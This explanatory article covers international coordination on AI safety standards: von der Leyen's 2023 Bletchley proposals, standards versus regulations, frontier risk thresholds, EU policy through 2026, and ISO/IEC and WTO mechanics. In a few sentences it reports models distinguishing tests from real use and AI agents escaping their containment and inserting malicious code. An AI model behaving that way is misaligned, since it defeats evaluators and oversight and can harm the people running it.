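# International coordination on AI safety standards and the EU's call for worldwide agreement

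## What did von der Leyen call for, and what is an AI safety standard?

International coordination on AI safety standards is the attempt by governments, standards bodies and AI companies to agree on common ways of making advanced AI systems safe and checking that they are. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission (the European Union's executive branch), called for such agreement on 2 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. She told the other leaders that "we need to establish AI safety standards that are accepted worldwide". The word "standard" has several meanings, and whether anyone has met her call depends on which one she meant.

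### The speech at Bletchley Park

The Commission published the prepared text as *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023). In the earlier of the two sessions in which she spoke, she drew lessons from older technologies. She used atomic energy to show the need for independent scientists with the resources to assess a danger and the freedom to speak about it. She then called for worldwide standards modelled on aviation, where, as she described it, investigators look into every error, publish what they find and follow up their recommendations. Her lesson from cybersecurity was to share warnings quickly. She cautioned that "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested", so above all, she said, developers have to act fast when something goes wrong, whether or not the model is already on the market.

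In the later session she turned these lessons into a framework with four pillars, in this order:

1. A thriving and independent scientific community that can evaluate AI systems. It would need public money and access to the best supercomputers, and she pointed to two European machines, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, that the EU had already opened to start-ups and testers.
2. Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
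3. A standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident that errors or misuse cause.
4. An international system of alerts "fed by trusted flaggers". She did not define the phrase. EU law on online platforms uses it for expert organisations whose reports of illegal content a platform must handle first.

The testing pillar's "procedures and standards for testing AI safety" cover only how people examine a model, so they are narrower than the "AI safety standards" mentioned in the earlier session, which could cover almost anything a developer does. Incident reports and alerts deal with what the tests miss, which fits her remark that testing can never be complete.

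Von der Leyen did not expect standards to be enough on their own. She argued that companies should carry more responsibility the more capable and risky their models are, but that public authorities are responsible for citizens' safety and so need binding rules and powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Her example was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then in the last stages of negotiation. The act would set up a European AI Office to oversee the most advanced models. Von der Leyen wanted this office to work with scientists, help develop standards and testing practices, act on alerts, and enforce the common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including those the British and American governments had just created.

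Under the plan, standards, test procedures and alerts would be international, but each jurisdiction would keep the power to compel companies. The speech contains no proposal for a treaty or a world regulator.

Seven weeks earlier she had been promoting a different institution, a scientific panel for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. She raised the idea with the G20 group of large economies in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, in the *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), and added that the effort would eventually have to reach the wider United Nations. Three days later, in the *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament, she said she wanted technology companies to take part alongside scientists and independent experts. She ended that passage by calling for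 "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI", a much broader subject than testing the most advanced models. At Bletchley she mentioned the panel only as the starting point for her thinking.

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of this sort in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is to follow in 2027. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, so the panel differs somewhat from what she described to the Parliament. It does not write or enforce standards, and the United Nations' *AI explained* describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

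### Standards, regulations and tests

Fort (2024) observed in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that people who discuss AI standards often mean different things by the term. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade offers a usable definition. It defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and with which compliance is not mandatory. A technical regulation can have exactly the same contents, but compliance with it is mandatory. A sentence about how a product must behave can therefore first appear in a standard and later be copied word for word into a regulation.

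The standards bodies' own definition, in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also requires that the document rest on consensus. The trade negotiators dropped that condition because they wanted their agreement to cover documents that some participants had opposed. They also treated every standard as voluntary, a point the standards bodies had left open. The agreement doesn't cover services, but its vocabulary is still useful for AI models that customers reach over the internet. In its terms, a standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding.

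Checking whether a standard has been met is called conformity assessment. Electropedia, using wording from an international standard, defines it as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils "specified requirements". The maker can sometimes do this, but in other cases an outside laboratory or certifier does. How strict the check should be depends on what happens if the product fails. According to *Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, the case for a mandatory scheme is stronger where the risks concern safety or health than where a fault merely makes something work less well.

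Fire extinguishers illustrate how standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment are related. Suppose a standards body publishes a document describing the test fire that an extinguisher of a given size should put out. That document is a standard, and manufacturers are free to ignore it. If a government then forbids shops to sell extinguishers that fail the test, its rule is a technical regulation. The laboratory that runs the test is doing conformity assessment, and so is the inspector who later checks the extinguisher on an office wall. ISO's *Conformity assessment* also uses the inspection example.

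For AI, the nearest thing to the test fire is an evaluation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a systematic assessment of an AI model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after its release. The report is the second edition in a series commissioned by leaders at Bletchley. An evaluation alone is not conformity assessment. It might show that a model can break into a simulated company network in two out of ten attempts, but nobody can say whether the model has passed until a document specifies how many successes are too many.

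The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances. An examiner may learn very little about the frontier models of 2026 from a test that was hard for those of November 2023, so a standard for such models needs revising far more often than one for fire extinguishers.

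### Managing a company, testing a model, limiting a risk

Fort uses a classification by two other researchers, Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, that sorts standards by purpose: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Shared terms and interfaces are useful, but they do not make a model safer on their own. The term "AI safety standard" usually refers to a way of managing a company, a way of testing a model, or a limit on acceptable risk, and an agreement on one of these may not cover the others.

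The best-known management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023, the month after the speech. A company that follows it plans its AI controls, carries them out, checks the results, corrects what failed and repeats the cycle. It must assess its risks and any serious effects its systems could have on people or society. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. But as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out, the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to define which risks are unacceptable. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that auditors can use it to learn whether a company has a procedure for assessing impacts, but not "what a model does when tested". Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one sold a far more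 dangerous model.

A testing standard would close part of that gap. For example, researchers have run AI agents through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, always with the same initial access, so that they could compare the models' progress. If laboratories in different countries all used the same starting point, tools, number of attempts and scoring, their results would be comparable. That would be useful, but the results could still mislead if the shared test were a poor one. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how much risk a model poses in the real world, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

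Neither of these settles how much danger is too much. Yet the standards profession builds that question into the word safety itself: WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of standards terms, has it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". On that definition nobody can call a model safe without first deciding what is unacceptable. The usual sequence in risk management is the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone has analysed a particular risk, and the judgement against those criteria later. (Confusingly, risk managers call that later judgement "risk evaluation", though it is a decision and not a test.)

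At present the companies largely set these limits themselves. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' frameworks on cyberattacks. OpenAI's, from April 2025, based its threshold on what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, based its threshold on the outcome, which was additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for the capability. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. An outsider could not easily tell whether either company was being lax, because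 both often rely on private tests.

Their remedy for deliberate misuse is to translate all such language into expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate the expected harm once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it, take the difference, and add up the differences across all routes. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $45 million, of which the model accounts for $25 million. They also multiply the AI-assisted harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public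 interface, lower for access that the company restricts, and possibly higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. A common limit would then cap the added harm at the same level for every company, and any company could set itself a stricter limit.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues present their own values for cyberattacks as illustrations, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on expected harm and proposed watching for a break in the rate of AI progress instead. Even a perfect estimate would leave a political choice, since somebody has to decide whether the model's benefits justify an expected harm of $25 million a year, or $1 billion.

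### What her words cover

In these terms, the testing pillar is clearly a request for testing standards. The incident pillar would need something closer to a management standard, because a company has to keep records, decide which incidents are significant and report them to someone who will follow up. So would the "solid, traceable corporate responsibility" that von der Leyen wanted in each firm's business model. On limits, she said only that responsibility should grow with capability and risk. That principle means some developers owe more care than others, but it doesn't set a point at which any of them must stop. Binding rules could set one, but she left their content to legislators.

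Laboratories in Brussels, Washington and Beijing could therefore run the same test on the same model and get the same score, and their governments could still draw three different conclusions from it. This would fully satisfy the testing pillar. It would be a weak version of "AI safety standards that are accepted worldwide", but the speech does not rule it out.

She also did not say who would have to accept the standards. On the day she spoke, ten countries, the EU and a group of leading AI companies endorsed the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement in which the governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and to develop shared standards "in due course". The ten countries included the United States but not China. China had, however, joined 27 other countries and the EU in the broader Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that national approaches might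 differ.

The size of a group affects what it can agree on. In Fort's assessment, a threshold for frontier models suits a small circle of like-minded governments, since it reflects their values and appetite for risk. The United States and China might manage standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. A forum open to the whole world does best with matters like interfaces, where everyone gains from taking part and few have to give anything up. If that is right, the two halves of von der Leyen's phrase conflict, because the more a standard says about safety, the harder it is to get worldwide agreement on it.

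Nor did she say who should write the standards. She mentioned the planned AI Office, which could help to foster them, and the new British and American institutes, but none of the organisations whose main business is writing standards. The bodies that matter most are these:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a private organisation of national standards bodies, which have equal votes.
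- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, is its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, and the two run a joint committee on AI.
- ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for telecommunications and also develops technical standards.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee writes standards to support the AI Act.
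- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023.
- The European AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees the most advanced models under the AI Act.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies, under various names, that test advanced models and study their risks; the United Kingdom launched its own at the Bletchley summit.

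## How has the EU's position changed since 2023?

By early 2025, von der Leyen was talking more about how Europeans could build and use more AI than about how to test it. She began discussing testing in her speeches again in the summer of 2026, and by that September she was offering to work on it with far fewer countries than a worldwide agreement would include.

### Investment and independence in 2025

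The AI Action Summit in Paris was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. In her address of 11 February 2025, which the Commission published as *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), von der Leyen treated safety as groundwork laid at the earlier summits. She said leaders had built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe", though such a consensus commits nobody to a test or a limit, and that this summit was for action. She also said that developers had released three new generations of increasingly powerful models in just over a year, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within another year. In 2023 she had cited the technology's complexity as a reason to correct errors fast, but in Paris she cited its speed as a reason for Europe to hurry, since "global leadership is still up for grabs".

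Most of the speech was about money and computing power. The EU was putting €10 billion into 12 "AI factories", which open public supercomputers to start-ups and scientists. Much larger "gigafactories" for training very large models were to follow. A group of investors and companies had pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe, and she announced that the EU would add €50 billion through a programme called InvestAI. She now held up CERN as a model institution instead of the IPCC. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share a machine that none of them could afford alone.

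She did defend the AI Act, but mainly as a convenience that gave 450 million people "one single set of safety rules" in place of 27 national ones. She also promised to make the Act easier to follow and to cut red tape. The common rules she praised applied only within the EU. She didn't mention shared tests, incident reports or alerts, which had made up three of her four pillars at Bletchley. The occasion partly explains this, because the French hosts had built their summit around action and investment, and a guest would naturally speak to that theme.

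In September 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament, "We set our own standards" (*2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2025). She was defending the EU's right to make its own environmental and digital rules, shortly after it had struck a trade deal with the United States. "Standards" here means technical regulations. Her statement is consistent with her 2023 call at Bletchley for worldwide agreement on AI safety standards, since a jurisdiction can write its own laws and still hope that others will accept its testing methods. But she had moved from asking foreign governments to join in to asking them not to interfere with the EU's rules.

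Elsewhere in that address, von der Leyen called for "Europe's independence moment", which included taking control of the technologies that will drive the European economy, according to Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. *New Europe must emerge*, a digest of the speech on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, reported that Europe also wanted to be home to the next wave of frontier technologies.

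In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*, given in South Africa in November 2025, Ursula von der Leyen presented a European plan for AI with three pillars: investment in computing, adoption across the economy, and international engagement. She did not repeat the call for worldwide standards, although the G20 was a natural place to do so because both the United States and China belong to it. Two years earlier, she had used the same forum to propose a scientific panel on AI. The second pillar's slogan, "AI First", meant that a company or public office with a new problem should begin by asking how AI could help. The third pillar involved sharing European capabilities such as Destination Earth, a computer model of the planet that had helped to forecast Hurricane Melissa 15 days ahead. She also described plans to build AI factories in Africa and connect them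 to Europe's.

The statement does not mention AI model testing, safety standards or incidents. The early warnings she described were weather warnings that AI was helping to provide.

### The return of testing in 2026

She returned to testing at a lunch of the G7 group of rich democracies in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, where she compared testing AI with testing planes and proposed that the EU and the United States lead together. Her aviation example at Bletchley had been the investigation of errors after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers test a plane before it carries passengers, so the Evian comparison concerns what a developer should have to show before release. Her proposal about leadership was also narrower, because an arrangement between the EU and the United States would leave other countries to follow. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and the EU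 has the most detailed law.

Three months later, von der Leyen gave AI risk a prominent place in her State of the Union address in Strasbourg on 16 September 2026. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, found her language on the subject unusually stark. She warned that capable models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves posed growing dangers. She referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them and inserted malicious code. She also cited concerns developers had voiced after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

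She based her argument for acting on the companies' own statements. She told the Parliament that their chief executives were saying "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", by which she apparently meant models that help to build their own successors. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

Two proposals followed. She would invite the main frontier labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", in the wording that The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) carried. To "pace the frontier" is to control how quickly frontier models improve. The phrase was the industry's. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, explained, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay four days earlier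 that asked rival labs for three things:

- to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities;
- to let outside evaluators work inside their companies;
- to seek an exemption from American antitrust law, which might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued on the eve of von der Leyen's speech that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. "The CEOs" were therefore less united than her sentence implied, although she referred only to "the most advanced companies". Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026), a German newspaper report, presented her speech as a break with President Trump, who had responded coolly to the executives' warnings.

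Her other proposal was for cooperation between governments. She said the EU would "step up together with our like-minded partners", naming Canada, the United Kingdom "and others". The work would cover "model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security and much more". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary issued with the speech, says the EU will "continue" this work, so the offer partly described existing contacts, such as those between government testing institutes. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

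Her industrial ambitions were also more modest than a year before. She said Europeans did not have to develop the frontier technology themselves to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. The Commission promised new initiatives in November for industrial AI in fields where Europe has good data, including health, transport and defence. A continent that expects to use frontier models built elsewhere has a strong interest in how their developers test them, which may help to explain why safety returned to the speech as the ambition to lead in AI declined.

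### Did the aim narrow from the world to like-minded countries?

The two speeches suggest that the EU's position has changed. In 2023 she wanted standards "that are accepted worldwide", and in 2026 she wanted to "team up" with friends. The partners she named did not include China or the United States, although she had wanted the United States as co-leader in June. Her broader comments on foreign policy, which the European Commission quoted in its summary, also fit this change. She said the EU would keep defending the rules-based international system but could "no longer rely on it as the only way to secure our interests", and she proposed new partnerships and coalitions as the alternative.

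That policy explains why Canada heads the list. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), which Prime Minister Carney attended, von der Leyen offered to make Canada the EU's first associate member, with a technology alliance as part of the package. She discussed China mainly as an economic problem, which would have made it awkward to propose a shared laboratory. The EU's trade deficit with China had reached €1 billion a day, and Europe depended on it for more than 80 percent of many critical raw materials.

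Still, this reading makes the 2023 position look more universal than it was. The group that planned shared testing methods at Bletchley already excluded China, and the only foreign bodies she then named as partners for the AI Office were British and American. The practical work was always going to start with a small group, but she has since dropped the stated goal that the rest of the world would accept the result.

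But much of the content survived. Model evaluation corresponds to the old testing pillar, and early warning is close to the old system of alerts. A standard procedure for reporting incidents has no obvious successor on the 2026 list, unless it falls under early warning or "much more". Verification and AI security are new. She did not define verification, but in arms control, and in most writing on AI agreements, it means checking that a party keeps its promises. This becomes necessary once companies or governments agree to slow down, because each will want proof that the others have done so. Verification is most useful between parties that do not trust one another, so it is strange to reserve it for the like-minded. AI security may cover anything from protecting models against theft to defending networks against AI-assisted attacks.

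The Commission President does not speak for the whole EU, and other European leaders were still asking for worldwide arrangements in the same month that the Commission offered something smaller. António Costa, the President of the European Council, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, addressed the UN General Assembly eight days after her speech. He called for a global architecture of AI governance under UN auspices, according to Κωστάκη's *Κόστα* (2026), a report for the Cyprus News Agency. At the same Assembly, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, had endorsed a joint declaration calling for greater oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026).

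The Commission's proposed next steps narrowed from "worldwide" to "like-minded" cooperation, but it is much less clear that the EU has given up the larger aim. For a year and a half in between, von der Leyen's main speeches hardly mentioned common safety work with anyone. Her position in September 2026 was therefore a retreat from Bletchley, but a return to the subject after Paris and the G20.

### Reactions to the September speech

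Most of the critics Soares and Jahangir interviewed objected to the means von der Leyen had chosen. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". The worry is that a regulator that adopts the companies' language may also adopt their preferred policies. Von der Leyen argued that a warning from the people who build the technology deserves to be believed. Her argument has some merit, since companies do not often ask to be slowed down. But a slowdown can also benefit whoever is ahead, and Amodei's plan included relief from competition law. A public authority would need its own evidence to separate a warning that may be sincere from a remedy that may be self-serving.

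Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening them. He accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". His immediate target was the AI omnibus, an amending law that delayed some of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission defends such laws as simplification. In her address, von der Leyen put the saving from its 12 omnibus proposals at around €17 billion a year in administrative costs, and said that companies needed faster permits and decisions. The figure covers every field of regulation, so it does not show how much of the saving comes from AI rules or whether any safety was lost. She had told the Paris summit that safety is in the interest of business, but she did not say in either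 speech which requirements the Commission counts as safety and which as paperwork.

Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was the most sympathetic of the four. Uuk welcomed how direct she had been about cyber capabilities, autonomous agents and self-improving systems. But Uuk thought Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. The Commission has a partial reply on evaluation, which is the first item it wants to work on with its partners. It can point to the AI Act on red lines, and Stanciuc noted that the Commission already held enforcement powers over the models in question.

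Von der Leyen had the power to give orders but issued an invitation, probably because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market. Pacing concerns how fast companies develop their next models, mostly in American laboratories, where the Commission has far less to enforce. Uuk's last question remains open and is the hardest, because answering it requires a decision about unacceptable risk that von der Leyen has avoided since 2023.

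Nicole Lemke, a senior researcher at the think tank interface, was concerned about whether Europe has enough expertise to be taken seriously. She read the invitation to the labs as a sign that Europe was positioning itself to govern frontier risks, but warned that expertise at the frontier compounds, in evaluating models as well as building them. Europe could skip the race to train the largest models, but it would still need "enough technical depth in models and hardware". Some sceptical members of the European Parliament pointed out more bluntly that most leading developers are based outside Europe, as Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported the next day.

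The Commission replies that value comes from using AI well in factories, hospitals and farms, and that the EU is building computing capacity anyway. This answers the economic worry better than the one about safety. A hospital can get excellent results from an American model without learning much about how to test whether it can write malware. If the EU's evaluators fall behind, they will have to rely on results from the labs or from a better-equipped partner. The offer to the United Kingdom, which has its own testing institute, therefore has a practical purpose as well as a diplomatic one. Crider also thought Europe's behaviour was inconsistent, because it knew it needed its own infrastructure but acted as if it could advance only through the large technology companies.

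### What followed by December

It is unclear whether the meeting with the frontier labs had taken place by early December 2026. Von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies in September, and there is no public sign of a guest list or a result. Two detailed accounts of the EU leaders' debate on AI in mid-November do not mention the meeting, although a report on such talks would have been useful to the leaders then. So far, the invitation is best treated as only an announcement.

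At an International AI Summit in Dublin in mid-October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that hacking and so-called rogue AI were undermining trust in the technology, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). The summit produced a six-point Dublin Declaration on Europe's approach to AI. In *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, Kitson (2026) expected the declaration to be the only thing people remembered about the summit.

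The EU's heads of government held their own meeting in Dublin on 13 November, the first they had devoted to AI. Costa had announced that it would cover competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and the EU's contribution to international cooperation on AI governance, in a post quoted by The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Two guests briefed the leaders: Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate well known for warning about AI. The choice of guests suggests that Costa wanted the leaders to hear about both the industry and the dangers. But Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first", and a preparatory note emphasised Europe's reliance on foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services and advanced models, according to EconoTimes'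 *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

Ukraine then took up much of the leaders' attention. American envoys had flown into Dublin to see President Zelenskiy, and the leaders had to settle who would represent Europe in peace talks. On the morning of the meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026).

The firmest statements on AI were about money. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them, and she estimated that its broader ambitions for technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion. Stanciuc had noted that morning that the gigafactories had yet to get properly under way because member states were still arguing over the EU's next long-term budget.

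Xinhua reported no decision by the leaders on risk. EU leaders do not normally adopt written conclusions at informal meetings like this one, so the lack of a decision does not by itself show that they disagreed. Costa stressed the importance of supervision and of international cooperation on AI governance. In Xinhua's account, he did not say which models should be supervised or whether the leaders backed von der Leyen's call to pace frontier AI development. The leaders are to return to the issue in February 2027, and AI's effect on society will be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit later that year.

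## How does a technical standard come to bind companies in several countries?

A technical standard becomes binding only when someone with power over a company, such as a legislature, a customer, an insurer or a court, holds the company to it. For the standard to bind companies in several countries, this has to happen in each one. Standards bodies cannot order companies to comply. ISO and IEC, for example, have no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

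### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their Directives, a common rulebook that took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced several separate sets of rules (ISO, 2026). Each ISO member is a national body, such as DIN in Germany, and has one vote in joint committees like the one on AI. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, join as an observer, or stay out. Companies have no vote, but their engineers take part as experts, whom the national bodies appoint to act in a personal capacity.

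A standard normally passes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** The participating members vote, usually over 12 weeks, on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must supply experts.
2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text.
3. **Committee draft.** Members comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee revises the text until its chair finds consensus.
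4. **Enquiry draft.** Every national body may vote, even one that stayed out of the committee. This takes 12 weeks.
5. **Final draft.** The national bodies vote again over six weeks, and nobody may make further technical changes. The committee skips this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
6. **Publication.**

Consensus at the third stage means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail, so one country cannot block a draft by itself. The objector can appeal.

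The later votes follow a stricter formula. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. Suppose that a committee has 24 participating members, of whom 17 vote yes and seven vote no. That is 71 percent in favour, so the draft meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on six countries that are not participating members:

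| What the six other countries do | Votes against, out of all votes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All six vote yes | 7 of 30 (23 percent) | Passes |
| Five vote yes, one votes no with technical comments | 8 of 30 (27 percent) | Fails |
| Five vote yes, one votes no without technical comments | 7 of 29 (24 percent) | Passes |
| All six abstain | 7 of 24 (29 percent) | Fails |

Countries that took no part in the drafting can thus decide the result. A government might dislike a limit on risk because it would hurt a national champion, but its standards body must recast that complaint as a technical one for its vote to count. If the body and the committee's leaders disagree about whether its comments are technical, the question goes to the board that manages the organisation's technical work.

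The voting and comment periods alone usually add up to 38 weeks. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. A committee that wants to publish sooner can release its working draft as a "technical specification" or a "publicly available specification", but these are intermediate documents, not full international standards.

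After publication, each national body can adopt the text as a national standard, change it or ignore it.

### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way is for a law to cite the standard. The law can cite either a particular edition or whichever edition is current. If it cites a particular edition, the requirements stay fixed until lawmakers amend the law, which is awkward for a technology that changes as fast as AI. If it cites the current edition, a private committee can change what the law requires without a vote in parliament, which some legal systems do not allow.

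Government purchasing can have a similar effect without new regulation. A health ministry, for example, might buy diagnostic software only from companies that meet a given standard. Governments that have joined the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement must base their technical specifications on international standards where suitable ones exist. Under EU procurement law, a public buyer that names a standard must also accept equivalent solutions.

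Private contracts can easily extend a standard across borders. If a German bank requires a software supplier in India to hold a certificate of compliance with a standard, the supplier breaches the contract if it loses the certificate, even if Indian law doesn't require one. The supplier may then put the same term in its own subcontracts. But a buyer can impose such terms only on a seller that needs the business. A developer with one of the two or three best models can often refuse, so contracts are probably a weaker tool for frontier models than for ordinary business software.

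Insurers can make a standard a condition of cover, or charge more to companies that don't follow it. In the 1890s American fire insurers paid for the electrical testing laboratory that became the product certifier UL, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. Those insurers had many fires to learn from, but no comparable record of claims exists for the most severe harms that AI might cause, so an insurer would find it hard to say which precautions deserve a discount.

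After something has gone wrong, a court hearing a negligence case asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A recognised standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do, but it rarely settles the matter. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug operators carried such radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could follow every published standard and still be found negligent if a court thought the standards had not kept up with known dangers.

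### What world trade law adds

All of these routes work country by country, so governments could choose different standards, but trade law pushes them towards the same one. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, if one exists, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis" for the regulation. The duty also covers a standard whose completion is imminent, so a government cannot always avoid it by legislating shortly before the standard is finished. If a regulation pursues a legitimate aim and follows the international standard, other countries must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can prove otherwise.

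The rule has a large exception. A government may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for example because of its climate, its geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include, but are not limited to, national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deception. Any government that wants its own rules for advanced AI could plausibly cite at least one of these objectives.

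A powerful member can nevertheless lose under the rule, as a dispute over sardines showed. The European Community had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. Peru, which exports a related fish, relied on an international food standard that let sellers use the word with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It held that a regulation cannot be "based on" a standard that it contradicts, but also that the complaining country must prove that the standard would have been effective and appropriate. For sardines, the question was whether shoppers would be misled. A country that challenged an AI rule would have to prove that the international standard kept people just as safe, and researchers still disagree about how to measure that.

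Enforcement has also weakened. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and since then a government that loses a case has been able to block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

Governments also disagree about which bodies' standards count as international, and the agreement does not list any. A WTO committee adopted six principles in 2000, which ISO/IEC reproduce in their Directives: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The United States holds that any organisation that follows these principles can write international standards, which would include US-based bodies such as IEEE, the engineers' association, in which individuals and companies take part directly. EU law on standardisation recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standards bodies. Each position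 suits the side that holds it, because European countries have many votes in organisations where each country has one, while American companies are prominent in bodies that admit companies.

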